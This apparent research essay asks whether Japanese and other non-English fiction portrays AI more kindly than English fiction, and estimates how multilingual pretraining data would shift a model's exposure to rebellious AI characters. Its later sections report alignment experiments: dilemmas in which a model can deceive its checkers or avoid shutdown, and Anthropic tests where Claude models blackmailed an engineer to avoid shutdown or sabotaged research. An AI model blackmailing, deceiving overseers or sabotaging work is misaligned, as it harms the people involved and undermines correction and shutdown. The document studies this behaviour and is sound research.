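The counts do not settle the matter, so people who believe in a national difference rely mostly on famous characters. The most important is Astro Boy, whom the manga artist Osamu Tezuka introduced in 1951. A scientist builds him to replace a dead son, is disappointed that he does not grow, and sells him to a circus. Astro Boy goes on to defend both humans and robots, whereas Frankenstein's creature turns violent after a similar rejection. An article in Philosophy Now contrasts Astro Boy with the Terminator and cites Frederik Schodt, his English translator, for the view that Astro Boy symbolizes Japan's rebuilding after the Second World War.

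Japanese officials have embraced the character too. The foreign ministry made him its envoy for safe overseas travel in 2007, according to *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* (2014), an essay on robot ethics. The essay also describes the same warmth in Makoto Nishimura, a Japanese robot builder who in 1928 called artificial humans the grandchildren of nature.

The researcher Danit Gal places countries on a range from treating AI as a tool to treating it as a partner. According to a summary of Gal's work in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), Japan is near the partner end, partly because of its popular culture, which includes Astro Boy, Doraemon and robot love stories such as *Absolute Boyfriend* (2008) and *Cyborg She* (2008). However, Japanese policy documents have been moving towards the tool end to match international discussions. So even if Gal is right about the fiction, Japanese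 text about AI may be less distinctive overall.

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024) begins with another example, the Japanese film *Sayonara* (2015), in which a real android plays a woman's faithful companion. The study contrasts it with American portrayals of AI companions, which it describes as mostly dystopian, citing *The Terminator* and *Her*. But *Her* (2013) is about a lonely man who falls in love with his computer's operating system. She eventually leaves him and her many other human partners, but she doesn't try to harm or control anyone, so a viewer could easily count her as a companion. If both American films count as dystopian, some of the difference between American and Japanese fiction comes from how the researchers defined the category.

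*Robot Dialectics* (2019), an Oxford Political Review essay for general readers, makes the strongest claim, describing the robots in Japanese media as "companions rather than enemies". Because this claim covers all of them, a single hostile robot would disprove it.

Writers have proposed several causes for the supposed difference. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) mentions the theory that Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, makes robots easier to accept because it recognizes spirits in all beings, including objects. Ōsawa, in a chapter on AI research in Japan, instead stresses a postwar ban on military technology that steered Japanese researchers towards civilian and life-saving robots. This would have given the public friendlier machines to read about. Either theory could help explain a difference in fiction, but neither is evidence that the difference exists.

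### Hostile Japanese machines and friendly American ones

Japanese fiction has plenty of dangerous machines. Tezuka himself wrote about a robot revolt in the manga *Metropolis* (1949), two years before he introduced Astro Boy. The central character of *Metropolis*, an artificial person called Michi, turns on humanity after discovering that Michi has no human parents. In Kōbō Abe's novel *Inter Ice Age 4*, from the late 1950s, a scientist builds a computer that predicts the future and has it simulate his own personality. The simulation comes to approve of a plot to have him killed.

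Some of the best-known recent anime combines both archetypes. In *AI Imaginaries in Asia*, Schneider and Yu (2025) summarize a study by Victor Marquet-Saget of five works: *Astroboy* (1980), *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), *Vivy: Fluorite Eye's Song* (2021), *Gene of AI* (2023) and *Pluto* (2023). Marquet-Saget finds that anime often balances fear of artificial creatures against friendlier AI characters. In *Vivy*, for example, an android singer spends a century trying to prevent a war in which AIs massacre humans. *Pluto* reworks a 1960s *Astro Boy* story in which a giant robot destroys the world's most powerful robots one by one.

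These five works are too few to give a rate, and Marquet-Saget probably chose them partly for their fame. But they show that searching a corpus for the title *Astro Boy* would find violent robots as well as a kind one.

Other Japanese machines are hard to classify. Lacia, the humanoid in Satoshi Hase's novel *Beatless*, is a teenage boy's devoted companion. She is also the interface of an immensely capable AI, in a world where such systems monitor people, predict their actions and use human-looking bodies to influence them. In Chōhei Kambayashi's novels, the pilot of the combat aircraft Yukikaze comes to accept its decisions, although it does not think like a person. Osawa and colleagues recommend both stories to AI researchers because their machines are neither simple servants nor simple rebels.

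American fiction has at least as many well-known friendly machines. Data is one of the most popular *Star Trek* characters. The list of films that Peiro and colleagues used includes *WALL-E*, about a lonely robot who cleans up an abandoned Earth; *The Iron Giant*, whose hero sacrifices himself to save a town; and *Robot & Frank*, about an old man's friendship with his care robot. *Big Hero 6* has Baymax, an inflatable nurse. *WALL-E* also has a villain, an autopilot that locks up the captain to keep the ship from returning to Earth. Like HAL in the novel of *2001*, it follows secret human orders.

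Counterexamples like these disprove the claim that Japanese robots are always companions, but not the more modest claim that they are companions more often. If 30 percent of Japanese AIs and 40 percent of American ones were rebels, both countries would have many rebels and even more non-rebels. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a difference, researchers would need about 360 randomly chosen characters from each country. Osawa and colleagues used 55 characters from one country and 52 from the other, and did not choose them at random.

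English-language fiction has also drawn on the contrast between a friendly East and a fearful West. In *The Creator* (2023), a Hollywood film by a British director, the United States wages war on the robots of "New Asia", where people live peacefully alongside them. Schneider and Yu place the film in a long line of Western fantasies about high-tech Asia that includes *Blade Runner*. In any comparison by language, the sympathetic robots in *The Creator* would count as positive English-language portrayals of AI, even though the story presents sympathy for robots as Asian.

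### Chinese and other traditions

Most of this debate compares Japan with the United States, although the proposal to add multilingual data is not limited to Japanese. The widest survey of other traditions is *Imagining AI*, a collection edited by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal that grew out of a 2018 to 2022 research project on AI narratives. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which Cave directs, each of its 25 chapters covers one region or culture, drawing on material from ancient philosophy to policy documents and science fiction. Such essays can show what a tradition contains, but not how often an average reader or a language model would come across it.

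Two of the chapters are about Chinese science fiction, and one begins its account more than two thousand years ago. In a well-known story from the *Liezi*, an ancient Daoist text, an inventor presents King Mu with an artificial man that can sing and dance. When it winks at the king's concubines, the furious king wants to execute the inventor, who quickly takes it apart to show that it is only leather, wood and glue. The king ends up full of admiration. The machine misbehaves but does not rebel, and nobody in the story concludes that such machines are dangerous.

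China's most successful science fiction films have an AI much closer to HAL. In *The Wandering Earth* (2019), a computer called MOSS runs a space station that accompanies the Earth on a journey out of the solar system. When the Earth seems doomed, MOSS prepares to abandon it to save the human embryos on board, and tries to stop an astronaut who wants to help the people below. World leaders had approved the plan in advance, so MOSS is arguably obedient, but in the 2023 prequel it turns out to have caused some of the disasters. Because the films were so popular, there is probably plenty of Chinese text about them, which would add a calculating, deceptive AI to a corpus.

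Soviet fiction also had both kinds of machine. The title of Anton Pervushin's chapter in *Imagining AI* refers to "the evil robot and the funny robot". In Anatoly Dneprov's story "Siema" (1958), a machine that can learn and talk decides to dissect its inventor to find out how a living brain works. In a 1964 children's novel by Yevgeny Veltistov, a robot boy named Elektronik runs away from his maker, befriends a schoolboy who looks just like him, and takes the boy's place in class. The book led to a popular television film. Elektronik resembles Doraemon, who also helps a lazy schoolboy, but Elektronik appeared five years earlier, in a country not known for loving robots.

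The android in the Tamil film *Enthiran* (2010), one of the few famous Indian films about a robot, is at different points a companion, a rebel and a loyal servant. A scientist builds it for the army and teaches it to feel, and it falls in love with his girlfriend. After a rival reprograms it, it copies itself and attacks the city. Once its maker has restored it, it obeys an order to take itself apart. The Korean film *Doomsday Book* (2012) has a simpler machine, a temple robot that the monks believe has reached enlightenment. Its manufacturer is alarmed and wants it destroyed. A keyword search might well find the word "threat" in a synopsis, although the only threat comes from people.

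Arabic writing about machines is older than any of these films. Noema's *Uncanny Valets*, an essay on the history of automata, describes a water clock with moving knights that the caliph of Baghdad sent to Charlemagne in about 807. It also mentions a widely read book by the Banū Mūsā, three brothers from Baghdad, about their mechanical inventions. These machines have no personality, so they are neither loyal nor disloyal. Arabic texts about them would make rebels and companions a smaller share of the training data, without replacing rebels with companions.

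The AI characters in these traditions are varied, and not all of them are friendly. A developer who added equal amounts of Chinese, Russian and Tamil text would add rebels as well as companions, in unknown proportions. The case for a difference from English is strongest for Japanese, mainly because Astro Boy and Doraemon are so prominent in Japanese fiction.

### Surveys of attitudes toward robots

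People also defend the popular contrast by pointing to Japanese enthusiasm for robots. Since the 1980s, writers have called Japan the "Robot Kingdom", a name that Sabanovic (2014) traces to a book by Schodt. Some scholars attribute this enthusiasm to Shinto and to friendly robots in the media. But Sabanovic points out that surveys comparing several countries cast doubt on the assumption that the Japanese are unusually accepting of robots.

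In a 2007 survey by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, a larger version of their 2005 study, 467 people from seven countries answered 14 questions designed to measure negative attitudes toward robots, including toward robots' social influence. Americans had the most positive attitude and Mexicans the most negative. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. About half the participants came from online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and the rest from universities, so neither group represented its country. Still, the Americans' result is hard to explain if friendly fiction reliably produces friendly attitudes.

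In a 2009 study mentioned in *Do we need Asimov's Laws?*, Karl MacDorman and colleagues compared attitudes toward robots among staff at a Japanese and an American university. They asked for opinions and used timed sorting tasks, in which people respond faster when two ideas are closely linked in their minds. The Japanese staff had much more experience with robots, but both groups had more pleasant associations with humans than with robots and linked weapons more strongly with robots than with humans. The researchers concluded that attitudes do not explain Japan's heavy use of robots very well, and that differences in history, economic structure and government policy may matter more.

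Behaviour also fits the stereotype poorly. *Global AI Ethics* reports that most Japanese families are unwilling to use robots to care for elderly relatives and prefer human carers, despite attempts to introduce the robots.

The surveys don't show that Japanese fiction is less friendly to robots than people think. They measure what participants feel, while a language model learns from what people have written. The two can differ, partly because stories need conflict. A reader can trust real robots and still enjoy a novel in which robots revolt, and someone who likes *Doraemon* may not want a machine to bathe their mother. The survey questions are also mostly about robots in general or existing products, which have little in common with fictional AIs like Skynet.

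Another reason is that a survey counts each person once, whereas a corpus contains more text from people who write more. A few journalists, officials, engineers and enthusiastic fans write far more about AI than everyone else, and their views may not be typical. In a study introduced by Schneider and Yu, Diletta Fabiani examines how the Japanese government discussed AI from 2021 to 2024 and concludes that the government is promoting AI more than the population is. If so, a model would learn a more favourable view of AI from official Japanese documents than a poll of Japanese citizens would show.

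Roboticists may influence Japanese text about AI in the same direction. The roboticists Gray (2026) studied in Japan often explained their openness to artificial beings by citing Shinto, Buddhism and the friendly robots of popular culture. Gray thinks particular research communities use these explanations to justify their work, and does not treat them as evidence of a single Japanese worldview. But the explanations are still part of the Japanese text about AI in a training corpus, whether or not the rest of the country agrees with them.

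Surveys also group people by nationality or background, not by the language they write in. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* compared European Americans, African Americans and Chinese people. Chinese participants cared more about feeling connected to an AI and less about controlling it than European Americans did. African Americans' preferences had features in common with both groups. Both American groups normally write in English, so a corpus sorted by language would not separate them.

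## Estimating how often a model meets each archetype

Nobody appears to have published a count of AI portrayals by language in a pretraining corpus. A formula can still show what such an estimate needs and how much the missing numbers matter. For each language in the corpus, it uses

- *s*, the language's share of the corpus, in tokens;
- *d*, the density of AI portrayals, which is the fraction of that language's tokens in passages that portray an AI;
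- *r*, the fraction of that AI text in which the AI is rebellious.

The rebellious share of all AI portrayals in the corpus is then

*R* = Σ *s d r* / Σ *s d*,

where each sum runs over all the languages. The bottom of the fraction is the amount of text that portrays AIs, and the top is the amount that portrays rebels. Replacing *r* with the fraction of companions gives the companion share. The two shares need not add up to 100 percent, because some AIs fit neither archetype.

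Researchers have measured or estimated *s*, but they have only one rough figure for *d*, which covers English, and none for *r* in any language. The surveys of films and novels don't provide one because they rated other things and did not sample a corpus.

The density of AI portrayals in English matters only relative to their density in other languages. *R* is the same whether they make up 1 percent of English text and 2 percent of Japanese text, or 0.1 percent and 0.2 percent. Even a perfect English figure would therefore be no help without a Japanese figure obtained in the same way.

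### What the 9.30 percent figure counts

The English figure comes from Tice and colleagues, who wanted to train a model on text containing very little about AI. They wrote a blocklist of 685 terms and applied it to DCLM, the English-only web corpus. It flagged 9.30 percent of the pretraining data, or about 46 billion of 500 billion tokens, and 7.88 percent of the midtraining data.

Some terms were enough to flag a document by themselves, including the names of 32 fictional agents such as Skynet and HAL 9000, the names of AI companies and AI safety organizations, and 151 general terms such as "LLM" and "transformer". A document was also flagged if it contained both one of 128 words for intelligent entities, such as "robot" or "autonomous system", and a word with negative associations, such as "kills", "dangerous" or "extinction". The two words could be anywhere in the document.

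This combination accounted for most of the flagged documents. But the individual keywords that matched most often were largely technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks". "Agents" together with "risk" also matched often, and would presumably flag a page about insurance agents and flood risk. Tice and colleagues describe the flagged text as mainly about science, software, biology and ecology, and military or government matters.

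The paper reproduces three flagged documents from the midtraining data. One is a news report about a public meeting on military AI ethics, which mentions a robot that looks for land mines. Another is a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a free networking course, but in which a guest later speculates about genocidal conflict with another humanlike species. The third introduces a list of six types of AI that developers should avoid. None of them has an AI character the way *2001* does.

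The researchers deliberately accepted such mistakes. They had labelled 529 documents, of which 230 discussed misaligned AI or showed other intelligent beings in conflict with humans. They designed the blocklist to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10 percent of the training data, so the 9.30 percent figure partly reflects the limit they chose.

It also counts every token of a flagged document, even if only one sentence mentions a robot. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people discuss AI in newspapers and on Twitter, avoids this problem for newspaper articles by keeping only the text within two sentences of a search term, an average of 84 words. The study is the closest thing to a measurement of AI discourse outside the work of Tice and colleagues, but it did not examine a pretraining corpus or compare languages.

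A few errors instead lower the estimate. The blocklist misses a page about a kind robot if the page contains no negative word and none of the listed names. DCLM's pages also date from before 2023, when people wrote much less about AI than they do now. For the older web text that Tice and colleagues used, 9.30 percent is still almost certainly far too high an estimate of how much text portrays AI characters. The blocklist also can't be used to estimate *r*, because it targets negative portrayals and misses many positive ones.

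### An example with English and Japanese

Suppose that AI characters are rebellious in 60 percent of English portrayals and 30 percent of Japanese ones. These assumed figures are far apart so that any effect of the language mix is easy to see. Suppose also that the two languages have the same density of AI portrayals. The calculation ignores all other languages. The table combines these assumptions with the language shares that Takase and Honda estimated, and its last column doubles the Japanese density.

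| Language mix | English | Japanese | Rebellious share, equal density | Rebellious share, Japanese density doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3% | 1.8% | 59% | 59% |
| Common Crawl | 43.0% | 4.2% | 57% | 55% |
| LLM-jp-3 | 63.4% | 36.4% | 49% | 44% |

For LLM-jp-3, assuming equal density, the share of rebels is (63.4 × 0.6 + 36.4 × 0.3) / (63.4 + 36.4), or 0.49. Rebels would make up about half of all AI portrayals even in this Japanese model's training data. For Llama 3.1, the share would be about the same as for a model trained only on English.

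With two languages the formula reduces to

*R* = 0.6 − 0.3*w*,

where *w* is the Japanese share of the AI portrayals. The 0.3 is the assumed gap between the languages. If the gap were 10 points instead of 30, switching from Llama 3.1's mix to LLM-jp-3's would lower the rebellious share by about 3 points instead of 10. If there were no gap, no change in the mix would make any difference.

Doubling the amount of Japanese text in Llama 3.1's training data would lower the share of rebellious AI portrayals by only about half a percentage point. To bring that share down to 50 percent, a third of the portrayals would have to be Japanese. If AI portrayals are equally common in Japanese and English text, that would take one Japanese token for every two English ones, whereas Llama 3.1 has an estimated one for every 51.

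A developer who kept all the English text would need about 26 times as much Japanese text, or about 7 trillion tokens. *FineWeb2* (2025), an open collection of web text in more than a thousand languages, has 331 billion words of Japanese. If a token is roughly a word, the developer would have to repeat that text about twenty times. Cutting the English text would be easier, but the model would then learn less from English about everything else.

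Under these assumptions, 30 percent of the AI portrayals in the added Japanese text would be rebellious. Adding it would therefore increase the total number of rebellious AIs in the training data while reducing their share. The formula can't be used to determine whether the share or the total matters more for behaviour.

Other languages could make a larger difference than Japanese. The Common Crawl row covers only English and Japanese, which together make up less than half of the archive. If every language except English had the Japanese values, the rebellious share for Common Crawl would be 43 percent instead of 57. But the evidence for friendlier AI characters is weaker for Chinese, Russian or Arabic than for Japanese, so this is close to the best case for the multilingual proposal.

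### Hollywood in Japanese, manga in English

The example treats all the AI characters in Japanese text as Japanese, but some come from Hollywood, and some of those in English text come from manga. Suppose a third of the AI portrayals in Japanese text concern American works and include rebels at the English rate, while a tenth of those in English text concern Japanese works and include rebels at the Japanese rate. Then *r* becomes 0.57 for English and 0.40 for Japanese. The gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 17, and the difference between the Llama 3.1 and LLM-jp-3 mixes falls from 10 points to 6.

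Individual pages can also contain two languages. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that a quarter of Common Crawl pages with at least 500 characters of text contained both English and another language in August 2026. A count that assigned each page a single language would mislabel some of the passages on these pages.

### Machine-translated pages

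Machine translation can bring English characters into other languages without anyone choosing to translate them. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) studied machine translation on the web using sentences from Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2017 and 2020. They took pairs of sentences that a program had matched as translations and merged them into groups, each containing the same sentence in two or more languages. The groups contained 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

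Of these translated sentences, 57 percent belonged to groups with at least three languages. The share of the whole web is much lower. Only 9.4 percent of English sentences and 17.5 percent of French ones had a counterpart in another language, including both originals and translations. Translations were more common in languages with less text online.

The researchers inferred that sentences found in many languages were machine-translated because their translations were worse. In eight translation directions among English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, a scoring program rated translations of sentences that existed in eight or more languages about 6 points lower than translations of sentences that existed in only two. Human translators would probably not translate the same sentence badly into eight languages.

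Mass-translated text also differs in subject from less-translated text. Linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic, and "conversation and opinion" made up 22.5 percent of sentences with one translation and 40.1 percent of those in eight or more languages. Books, arts and entertainment fell from 8.0 to 5.4 percent. When Thompson and colleagues searched online for a sample of the sentences in eight or more languages, most came from low-quality articles, such as tips for new boat owners, which seemed to have been written in English and translated to earn advertising money. Mass translation may therefore spread fewer film villains than its volume suggests. It could affect the estimate mainly by filling the smaller languages with advice articles, which would lower *d* there.

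Japanese has a lot of original text, so it is probably less affected than the smaller languages. Still, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) found a noticeable difference from English in *HPLT 3.0*, an open collection of 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages. Speakers of 23 languages read random samples and marked text that looked unnatural, which included obvious machine translation, repeated boilerplate and word lists meant to attract search engines. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of unnatural text was 13 to 23 percent for Japanese and 0 to 5 percent for English. These judgments are subjective, however, and one Czech reader marked 34 percent of the texts as unnatural while another marked only 1 percent.

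Software can't reliably replace such readers. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) tested detectors on legislative, conversational and medical text. The better detectors did well on the kind of text they had trained on, but how well they caught machine translations varied with the subject, the translation system and the length of the text. A detector trained on legislation might well miss a machine-translated review of *The Terminator*.

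Some developers translate English text on purpose. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) describes a corpus in ten languages that researchers made by translating a high-quality English dataset sentence by sentence. They then used it to train a model from scratch. A corpus like this can have a low English share and still contain exactly the same AI characters as the English original, so *s* changes in the formula but *R* does not.

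### Text written by AI

Language models now write part of the web. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8 percent of English-only pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, compared with 17.0 percent of pages with no English. The gap grew from 6.5 percentage points in January 2025 to 15.8 by August 2026.

It is hard to say how model-written text affects the estimate. Models trained to be helpful might write about AI more favourably than people do, or they might reproduce the familiar AI rebels when asked for science fiction. A model trained mostly on English might also use AI characters from English-language writing when it writes in Japanese. A count based on pages from 2022 would not reliably describe a corpus collected in 2026, and the error would probably be larger for English than for other languages.

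### Famous characters and ordinary news

A corpus contains far more text about a few famous characters than about all the others, which makes *r* hard to interpret. Suppose half the AI portrayals in Japanese text are of Doraemon, who is not a rebel, and 60 percent of the rest are rebellious, the same rate as in English. Then *r* for Japanese would be 0.3, as in the example, but adding Japanese text to an English corpus would lower the overall *r* only by adding portrayals of Doraemon.

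How developers remove duplicates can distort this further. Oepen and colleagues removed near-identical pages across their whole collection for most languages, but only within each crawl for English, Russian and Chinese, to save computing time. An English synopsis of *The Terminator* could appear once for every crawl that collected it, while a Japanese page about Doraemon would appear only once. Both methods would keep a hundred different reviews of the same film.

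Fiction is also only a small part of what people write about AI. Oepen and colleagues labelled text in 104 languages by type and found that narrative, especially news reports, was usually the most common. In the larger European languages, text describing a product to sell it was about as common or more common. Most passages about AI in such text treat it as a tool or a business rather than a rebel or a companion.

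If only one AI passage in ten featured an AI as a character, and the assumed rates applied to those passages alone, rebels would make up 6 percent of English AI discourse and 3 percent of Japanese. Switching from Llama 3.1's mix to LLM-jp-3's would then lower the rebellious share of all AI discourse by about one percentage point. Research and forum posts about AI risk might raise the English figure, since they describe misbehaving AIs at length and many are in English.

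The formula also gives every portrayal the same weight, which may be wrong. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers further trained models on 6,000 stories about human characters, and the models more often took on the traits of characters who resembled an assistant. If this also holds for pretraining, a patient human librarian could influence a model more than a murderous robot does, but a count of AI characters would leave out the librarian.

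### How to make the count

Researchers could measure *d* and *r* with public data. HPLT 3.0 is a convenient source because it covers English and other languages and labels text by type. FineWeb2 excludes English, but its sister corpus, FineWeb, covers it. With either source, they should first remove duplicates the same way for every language.

Classifying every document with a language model would be expensive. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) found that having a model classify documents from the Slovak part of FineWeb2, using only the first 400 characters of each, cost $3.42 per thousand. At that rate, classifying the 400 million Japanese documents in FineWeb2 would cost about $1.4 million, while a random sample of a million would cost about $3,400. Classifying whole documents would cost more but is probably necessary, because a document may not mention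 a robot until its third paragraph.

If one document in a thousand portrayed an AI character, a million documents would contain about a thousand portrayals. If the portrayals were independent, that would be enough to estimate *r* to within about 3 percentage points. But many would be of the same few characters, so the uncertainty would be larger, and the researchers should also report *r* with the most frequent characters left out.

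A keyword search could reduce the work by selecting likely pages first. People who know each language's fiction would have to write the word lists, because a list translated from English into Japanese could miss a page about Doraemon that never uses the word "robot". The researchers would also have to read some of the rejected pages to see what the lists had missed.

The next step is to build a classifier that decides whether a passage portrays an AI and, if so, whether that AI is a rebel, a companion, both or neither. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) describes a method that could be adapted, although it was used to rate educational value. People first labelled English documents, and a majority agreed on 78.5 percent of them. The researchers then machine-translated the labelled documents into 35 European languages. Doing the same for AI characters is risky because all the examples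 of rebels would come from English text.

Another option is to translate everything into English and use a single classifier. Hugging Face has already translated a large part of FineWeb2, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset* (2026). The dataset covers more than 500 languages and keeps each passage next to its original, so speakers of the original language can check whether the translation has made a robot sound more menacing. It is not a random sample, because Hugging Face used quality ratings to choose documents where ratings were available, which could favour encyclopedia articles over fan discussions.

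Native speakers should then label some of the passages without seeing the classifier's answer, to check it. Šuppa and colleagues had an AI agent search the Slovak corpus for systematic defects, and it flagged a group of websites as full of machine translations. A native speaker who didn't know where the documents came from found a defect in only 7 percent of those labelled, about the same as in a random sample. The pages could still be fluent translations, but the labels didn't justify removing them.

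The labels also make it possible to correct the classifier's count. If it catches a fraction *c* of the real portrayals and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the other documents, then

true share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

Suppose a classifier flags 1 percent of documents, catches 80 percent of the real portrayals and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest. The true share is 0.63 percent, and about half of the flagged documents are mistakes. Researchers need separate values of the catch rate *c* and the false-flag rate *f* for each language. One of the detectors that Visokay and colleagues tried caught only 15 percent of the AI-written text in languages other than English, so they used it only on English pages. They also checked their detectors against pages from before 2022, when almost any page flagged as AI-written was a mistake.

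Finally, the speakers should record which work each character comes from, where that work was first published, and whether the passage itself looks translated. HTML tags can help identify translated passages. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) used them to remove pages that translation software had probably produced. A skilled human translation of an American novel has no such tags, but a reader can usually recognize the title or the characters.

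The researchers could then calculate *r* for each language twice, once for all its text and once for works that originated in it. A gap that appeared only in the second calculation would mean that Japanese fiction is friendlier to AI but ordinary Japanese web text is not. Adding more Japanese web text would then hardly change the mix of characters, so a developer would have to select Japanese works instead.

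## How text about AI affects a model's behaviour as an AI

The number of rebellious AIs in a corpus would matter only if such characters change how a model behaves. Tice and colleagues tested this most directly, by pretraining four models on data that differed only in its text about AI. The unfiltered model learned from ordinary English web text. The filtered model learned from the same text without the documents the blocklist had flagged, and other documents were repeated to make up the volume. The other two models learned from the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, written by language models, that made up about 1 percent of the data. One model's synthetic documents showed AIs misbehaving, and the other's showed them behaving well.

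The researchers then gave each model thousands of dilemmas with two possible actions. In one, the model has to design its successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' official goals, or make it loyal to the model's own values and hide this from the people checking. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the dilemmas from material about AI safety, including *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which AI systems deceive their developers. The misaligned action always offers the AI some practical benefit, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The prompts told the base models that they were AIs, so the answers show their alignment prior for that persona.

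The researchers generated documents about AIs in situations similar to those in the main set's 2,671 questions. Each question had about 2,800 documents in which the AI chose well and about as many in which it chose badly. The documents imitated research papers, news articles, lectures, science fiction and film synopses, and explained why the AI had avoided the other option. Another 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they show whether an effect extends beyond the situations in the added text.

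The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action, first as a base model and then as a finished assistant with the instruction "You are an AI assistant."

| Model | Main questions, base | Held-out questions, base | Main questions, finished | Held-out questions, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
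| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, cutting the base model's rate of misaligned choices on the main questions from 45 to 9 percent. Removing most text about AI cut the rate only to 31 percent. Bad examples raised it to 51 percent and made no difference on the held-out questions. Filtering combined with good examples lowered the base model's rate to 4 percent, but most of that extra benefit disappeared after post-training.

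A model that guessed would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 45 and 51 percent are both close to guessing. The unfiltered model was also the most likely to favour an option because of its position. Every question appeared with its options in both orders, so this bias pulls a model's score towards 50 percent. It could explain part of the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models, and that gap is the main evidence that ordinary web text about AI does harm.

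On a separate personality test, the base model trained without text about AI scored higher than the unfiltered one on unpleasant traits such as narcissism. The researchers think it had learned little about how an AI should behave, which moved its answers closer to chance.

### After post-training, and with later documents

All four models received the same post-training, which lowered the unfiltered model's rate on the main questions only from 45 to 41 percent. The safety examples in post-training were mostly about refusing harmful requests, whereas the test questions are about AIs that deceive people or seek power. The model trained with aligned documents got slightly worse after post-training but remained much better than the others.

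The model with misaligned documents improved the most and ended up better than both the unfiltered and filtered models. Tice and colleagues do not have a firm explanation, but they suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, as other researchers have found with toxic text.

The result differed when the bad examples came later. The researchers trained further models with documents added only during midtraining, or in a short extra stage after it, using about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. The next table gives the rates on the main questions, with the same instruction given to the finished models.

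| When the documents came | Misaligned documents, base | Misaligned documents, finished | Aligned documents, base | Aligned documents, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 51% | 27% | 9% | 12% |
| Midtraining only | 67% | 47% | 6% | 20% |
| After midtraining | 74% | 48% | 1% | 14% |

Misaligned documents added late in training pushed the base models well above chance, and the finished models were still somewhat worse than the unfiltered one, at 41 percent. This is better evidence than the first experiment that text about misbehaving AIs can make a model misbehave. But stories about HAL and the Terminator are scattered throughout ordinary web text, which most resembles the first row, where the finished model improved. A full run cost about $35,000, and the researchers trained only one model of each kind, so they can't say how much the results would vary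 between runs.

Telling the finished unfiltered model that it was an AI assistant raised its rate of misaligned choices on the held-out questions from 29 to 39 percent. This would make sense if web text had taught it to associate AIs with bad behaviour. The filtered model's rate barely changed, from 25 to 26 percent. In Meta's Llama 2, which the researchers tested for comparison, the same instruction lowered the rate from 43 to 26 percent. Llama 2's post-training had presumably linked the words "AI assistant" with good behaviour strongly enough to outweigh any bad associations from the web.

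### Friendly fiction did worse than direct examples

The synthetic documents were mostly short and direct, unlike novels. In a separate comparison, Tice and colleagues used stories, which are closer to what a developer would add to a corpus by including *Doraemon*. One set contained 5,219 rewritten works of public-domain fiction, totalling 881 million tokens, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. Another contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous entity with an invented name, set in many places and periods.

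The researchers added each set of stories to the midtraining data of a filtered model. Both sets reduced misaligned choices much less than the synthetic documents did. When the prompt identified the model as the invented entity, the model did better than the unfiltered one, so stories may create a good prior for a persona other than "AI assistant".

There are several possible reasons for the weak result. Long stories are mostly plot, scenery and other characters, and the AI is often a minor figure. In a discussion of an earlier draft, the researchers guessed that the stories about the invented entity had perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how it should behave. The stories also seldom involved anything like the test dilemmas. A story about a loyal friend on a raft offers a model little guidance on whether to deceive its developers, and a small model may be unable to connect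 the two.

All of these models learned almost entirely from English. The main exception was about 100,000 multilingual conversations in post-training. The questions were in English too. The experiments therefore show that text about AI can affect behaviour within one language, but not whether Japanese stories would have the same effect or whether that effect would appear when the model answers in English.

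### Anthropic's experiments with Claude

Kutasov and colleagues tested much more capable models in more realistic scenarios. In the best-known one, an AI that handles a company's email learns that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The AI can threaten to expose him. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96 percent of runs, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a blackmail rate of zero.

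Researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave, and then gave it some ordinary chat training. The model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without the stories, even though the stories were not about blackmail or similar test scenarios.

Training on a larger dataset that combined documents about the constitution with stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The researchers also added about 12,000 stories in which the narration describes how a character copes with criticism or sets boundaries in a difficult conversation. These lowered the rates of blackmail and other misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers are unsure whether the stories' emphasis on mental health mattered, or whether any stories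 about kind and ethical AIs would have worked as well.

The third finding comes from a scenario in which an AI can sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. The difference fits the idea that safety training had improved the Claude character in particular, and that the model fell back on its general expectations about AIs when it played a different one.

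These findings are the main support for the researchers' view that science fiction was the likely source of the behaviour. Anthropic also shared this view publicly. Euronews (2026) quoted the company as saying the behaviour originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil".

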